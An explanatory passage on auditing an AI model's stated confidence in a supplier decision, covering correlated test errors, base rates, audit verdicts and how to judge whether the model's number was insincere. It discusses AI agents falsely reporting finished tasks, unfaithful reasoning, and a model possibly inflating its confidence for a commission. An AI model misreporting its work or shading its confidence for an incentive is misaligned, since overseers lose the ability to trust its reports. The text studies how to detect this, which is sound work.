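Multiplying the two ratios wouldn't help, because they compare different things. The ratio for the late delivery compares two probabilities for the order, and the ratio for the probe reading compares two possible estimates inside the model. The Regulator tells experts to check that findings concern the same issue and the same pair of accounts before combining them.

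### When two tests raise a flag

In many cases nobody can settle the matter by reading the file, and the auditor has only tests that are sometimes wrong. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose 10% of stated numbers are unsupported, and a test flags 70% of those and 10% of the sound ones. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 0.70 ÷ 0.10 = 7, and

odds after one flag = 1/9 × 7 = 7 to 9, a probability of 44%

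The 70% figure is the share of unsupported numbers that get a flag, so it is not the probability that a flagged number is unsupported. Lawyers call confusing the two the prosecutor's fallacy.

If a second test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, then

odds after two flags = 1/9 × 7 × 7 = 49 to 9, a probability of 84%

The independence matters as much here as it did for the letters. Suppose there is a chance c that the second test merely repeats the first one's result, for instance because both rely on the same model to read the file. The second flag then has

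likelihood ratio = (c + 0.7 × (1 − c)) ÷ (c + 0.1 × (1 − c))

With c = 0.2, the ratio is 2.7 and the probability after two flags is 68%. That probability is 55% with c = 0.5 and stays at 44% with c = 1. An auditor who multiplies by 7 twice without checking for a shared source of error makes the same mistake as the model. The Regulator warns experts about this mistake too, and also calls it double-counting.

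Tests that use AI models are especially likely to share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, more so if they come from the same developer or share a base architecture. More accurate models also had more errors in common. The two best models could therefore be less independent as checkers than a good model and a very different one.

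Clean results count as well. A test that doesn't flag the number has a ratio of 0.30 ÷ 0.90, or 1/3, so one flag and one clean result leave a probability of only 21%. The auditor has to report both kinds of result, because someone who mentions only the flags could make almost any model look bad. Five independent tests on a sound number will produce at least one flag 41% of the time.

### Screening thousands of decisions

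Suppose a company runs the first test on 10,000 decisions. The test flags 700 of the 1,000 unsupported numbers and 900 of the 9,000 sound ones, so more than half of the flags are wrong. If only 2% of the numbers are unsupported, 140 flags are right and 980 are wrong.

*HALLMARK* (2026) shows this problem in AI models that check reference lists for invented entries. If 2% of entries are invented, 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags are right, compared with 9.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which catches fewer invented entries but raises far fewer false alarms. Those shares imply likelihood ratios of about 2 and 5. Some DeepSeek models catch at least 89% of the invented entries, but fewer than 3% of their flags are right. A high detection rate alone is therefore a poor reason to choose a test.

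*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) gives another example, a detector for false reports by AI agents that they finished a task. When it flags 10% of cases, it catches 72% of the false reports, and half of its flags are wrong. That is accurate enough for choosing which cases a person should read, but not for blaming an agent automatically. Adding an AI judge helped only modestly, although each method caught some false reports that the other missed.

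The company could instead act only when two independent tests both flag a number. If 10% of the numbers are unsupported, this rule produces 490 correct flags and 90 false ones, but misses 510 of the 1,000 unsupported numbers. The company would find more of them by reading the 1,600 files flagged by the first test, if it can afford the readers.

This arithmetic requires a measured false-alarm rate, so the auditor needs cases with known answers. For stated probabilities, these can be test files whose right answer can be computed. Known cases are harder to get for some other tests. *SIFT* (2026) points out that nobody can directly observe whether a model's written reasoning produced its answer. Researchers have to create known cases, for example by planting a decisive clue that the reasoning leaves out, or ask experts to judge.

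A small set of known cases leaves the test's false-alarm rate very uncertain. If the test flags 10 of 100 sound files, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%, at 95% confidence. The probability after one flag could then be anywhere from 31% to 61%, even if the 70% detection rate is exact. With 100 false alarms in 1,000 sound files, that probability range narrows to between 39% and 49%.

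The known cases must also resemble the ones that people audit. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) used human annotations in which about 69% of the unfaithful reasoning accompanied wrong answers. The usual automatic measures failed on those cases. Audits tend to start because something went wrong, such as a late order, so a test checked mainly on successful decisions may have a much higher error rate on the decisions that get audited.

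### Five verdicts

An auditor needs a different term for each kind of result, because readers will otherwise take "we found a problem with the number" to mean that the model lied.

| Verdict | When it fits | Example of suitable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | The model gave the actual outcome a probability of zero | "The model stated 1.00, and the order was late." |
| Unsupported by the recorded evidence | The number lies outside the range that reasonable assumptions about the saved file allow | "The file supports 0.71 to 0.78, and the model stated 0.80." |
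| Inconsistent with internal signals | The gap is unusually large for this model and this probe | "The gap was 0.30. Only 2% of comparable files have one that large." |
| No fault found | The auditor ran suitable tests, and none revealed an error | "Two replay tests and a reading of the file revealed no error." |
| Not auditable | The record lacks something that the judgement requires | "The provider did not save the letters, so the auditor gives no opinion." |

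Financial auditors already distinguish the second verdict from the last. Under IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), an auditor gives an adverse opinion when they have enough evidence and find serious, widespread errors in a company's accounts. If they can't get enough evidence and think any undetected errors could be just as serious, they give a disclaimer of opinion and have to explain why they couldn't get the evidence.

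That explanation would matter in an AI audit too. A provider whose model double counts would much prefer a verdict of "not auditable" to one of "unsupported", and it can get the preferred verdict by losing the record. The auditor should therefore state whether the record never existed, disappeared or was withheld. Under the Irish standard, an auditor who is refused access to evidence asks management to lift the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor usually takes the matter to the people who oversee the company.

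### Why "no fault found" is weaker than "verified"

In the illustrative figures, the test misses 30% of unsupported numbers. A clean result lowers the probability that a number is unsupported from 10% to 3.6%, and a second, independent clean result lowers it to 1.2%. If half of all numbers were unsupported, one clean result would still leave a probability of 25%. If both tests have the same blind spot, the second clean result adds nothing.

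*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested software that detects copied news articles by comparing their text. The software linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to the original but none of the versions that three language models had reworded. A company could run similar software on every supplier file and find no copied letters, even if two referees had described the same inspection in different words.

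The Forensic Science Regulator draws the same distinction for laboratory work. An expert can report as a fact that a search found no trace of a substance, but it doesn't follow that there was none to find. *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025), by the staff of the international auditing standards board (IAASB), shows the standard wording accountants use for finding nothing wrong. After only a limited check, an accountant writes that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a misstatement, and must add that this gives "substantially lower" assurance than a fuller examination would.

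Calling a stated confidence "verified" would mean that the auditor had established the right number and the model had stated it. An auditor can establish the right number for a test file with a computable answer, but seldom for a real file, where a careful reading usually gives a range. A number inside that range passes the check, but this doesn't show that it is better than the others in the range.

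### The verdict on the 0.80

The recorded evidence did not support the model's stated confidence of 0.80. The file showed that both letters rested on one inspection, so it supported a confidence of 0.67.

Someone could defend the 0.80 by arguing that the second letter still added something. Shao and colleagues calculated how much a second report from one source is worth when it is neither a copy nor fully independent. For reports that are right 65% of the time, it is worth 0.53 of an independent report if the correlation between their errors is 0.3, and 0.24 if the correlation is 0.6. If the same fractions applied to the second letter, they would give

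correlation 0.3: 2 × 2^0.53 = 2.9 to 1, a probability of 0.74

correlation 0.6: 2 × 2^0.24 = 2.4 to 1, a probability of 0.70

Even the more generous figure is below the buyer's threshold of 0.75. To reach 0.80, the second letter would have to count in full.

A better defence is that the starting rate was too low, because this supplier makes castings and 75% of casting makers deliver on time. Starting from 75%, one inspection's worth of evidence supports 0.86. But in the replay without either letter, the model stated 0.50, so it had started from the rate for new suppliers. This defence therefore can't explain how it reached 0.80. The verdict should still name the starting rate, because a reader who prefers the other rate will disagree about what the buyer should have done.

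The replays also show that the model's mistake was to treat the second letter as new evidence. Its stated confidence fell when the auditor removed either letter, but stayed at 0.80 when the auditor changed the second letter's date to suggest a second inspection.

Some other models also count copies of one report as separate evidence. In tests by Shao and colleagues, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three identical reports from one source the weight of 2.9 independent ones. Metales and colleagues showed older models false claims about invented people. The small model phi4 accepted 21% of the claims after one news report and 90% after three identical reprints. Adding a note that the reprints came from a single source made no significant difference to phi4. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of the claims after one report but none after three reprints with the note. Gemini overcorrected, because learning that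 other reports are copies of the first is no reason to distrust the first.

The auditor could write the verdict like this:

*The recorded file supported a probability of 0.67, assuming that half of new suppliers deliver on time. The model stated 0.80 because it counted one inspection twice. The error changed the decision, because the buyer's threshold was 0.75.*

The verdict leaves out the late delivery and would be the same if the order had come on time. A cautious auditor could ask a colleague who doesn't know about the delivery to read the file and work out a confidence figure independently.

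### What it would take to call the number insincere

A stated confidence can be wrong without being dishonest. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI models, uses a common definition of lying, under which the speaker must believe the statement is false and intend the listener to accept it as true. Calling the 0.80 insincere requires evidence only about the model's belief, but that is still hard to get. The auditor would have to show that the model had an internal estimate and that this estimate was clearly below 0.80 when the model stated its number.

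The probe's 0.70 is the only evidence for that, and it is weak. Sarfati and colleagues describe overconfidence in the forecasters they studied as "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report", but they trained their probes on outcomes, so the probes could be correcting errors that the models had not detected.

The replays are evidence against insincerity. Suppose the model had privately counted the inspection once, arrived at 0.67 and raised the number to get the order signed. Removing the redundant letter would have left its estimate at 0.67, and it would have had the same reason to state 0.80. Instead, the stated number fell to 0.67, as an honest double count predicts. (A model that exaggerates only when a second letter provides cover would behave the same way, so this doesn't rule out deceit.)

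If the model correctly said, when asked, that the letters share a source, that wouldn't prove much. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-5.5 papers from clinical trials and asked which of two new papers came from an independent trial. GPT-5.5 answered correctly in all ten attempts for each of three medical claims. But when it weighed the evidence in separate conversations, it counted a second paper from the same trial as independent confirmation in all five attempts for each claim. In two later sets of papers, an instruction to group the evidence by trial reduced this error from four attempts in five to none. GPT-5.5 could recognize the overlap but didn't account for it unless told to. This is a failure of reasoning, and it can be explained without assuming a motive.

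The auditor could get more persuasive evidence by changing the incentive and leaving the letters alone. This would mean replaying the file with and without a sentence saying that the provider earns a commission on signed orders. If the model stated 0.67 without the sentence and 0.80 with it, over enough runs and in several wordings, the letters could not explain the difference. The auditor would then need to show that the original prompt or the model's training contained a similar incentive, and that the model's other actions, such as how much spare stock it ordered, were consistent with 0.67. Even then, it might be better to report these observations and let a court decide whether the model was dishonest, as the Forensic Science Regulator requires of its experts.
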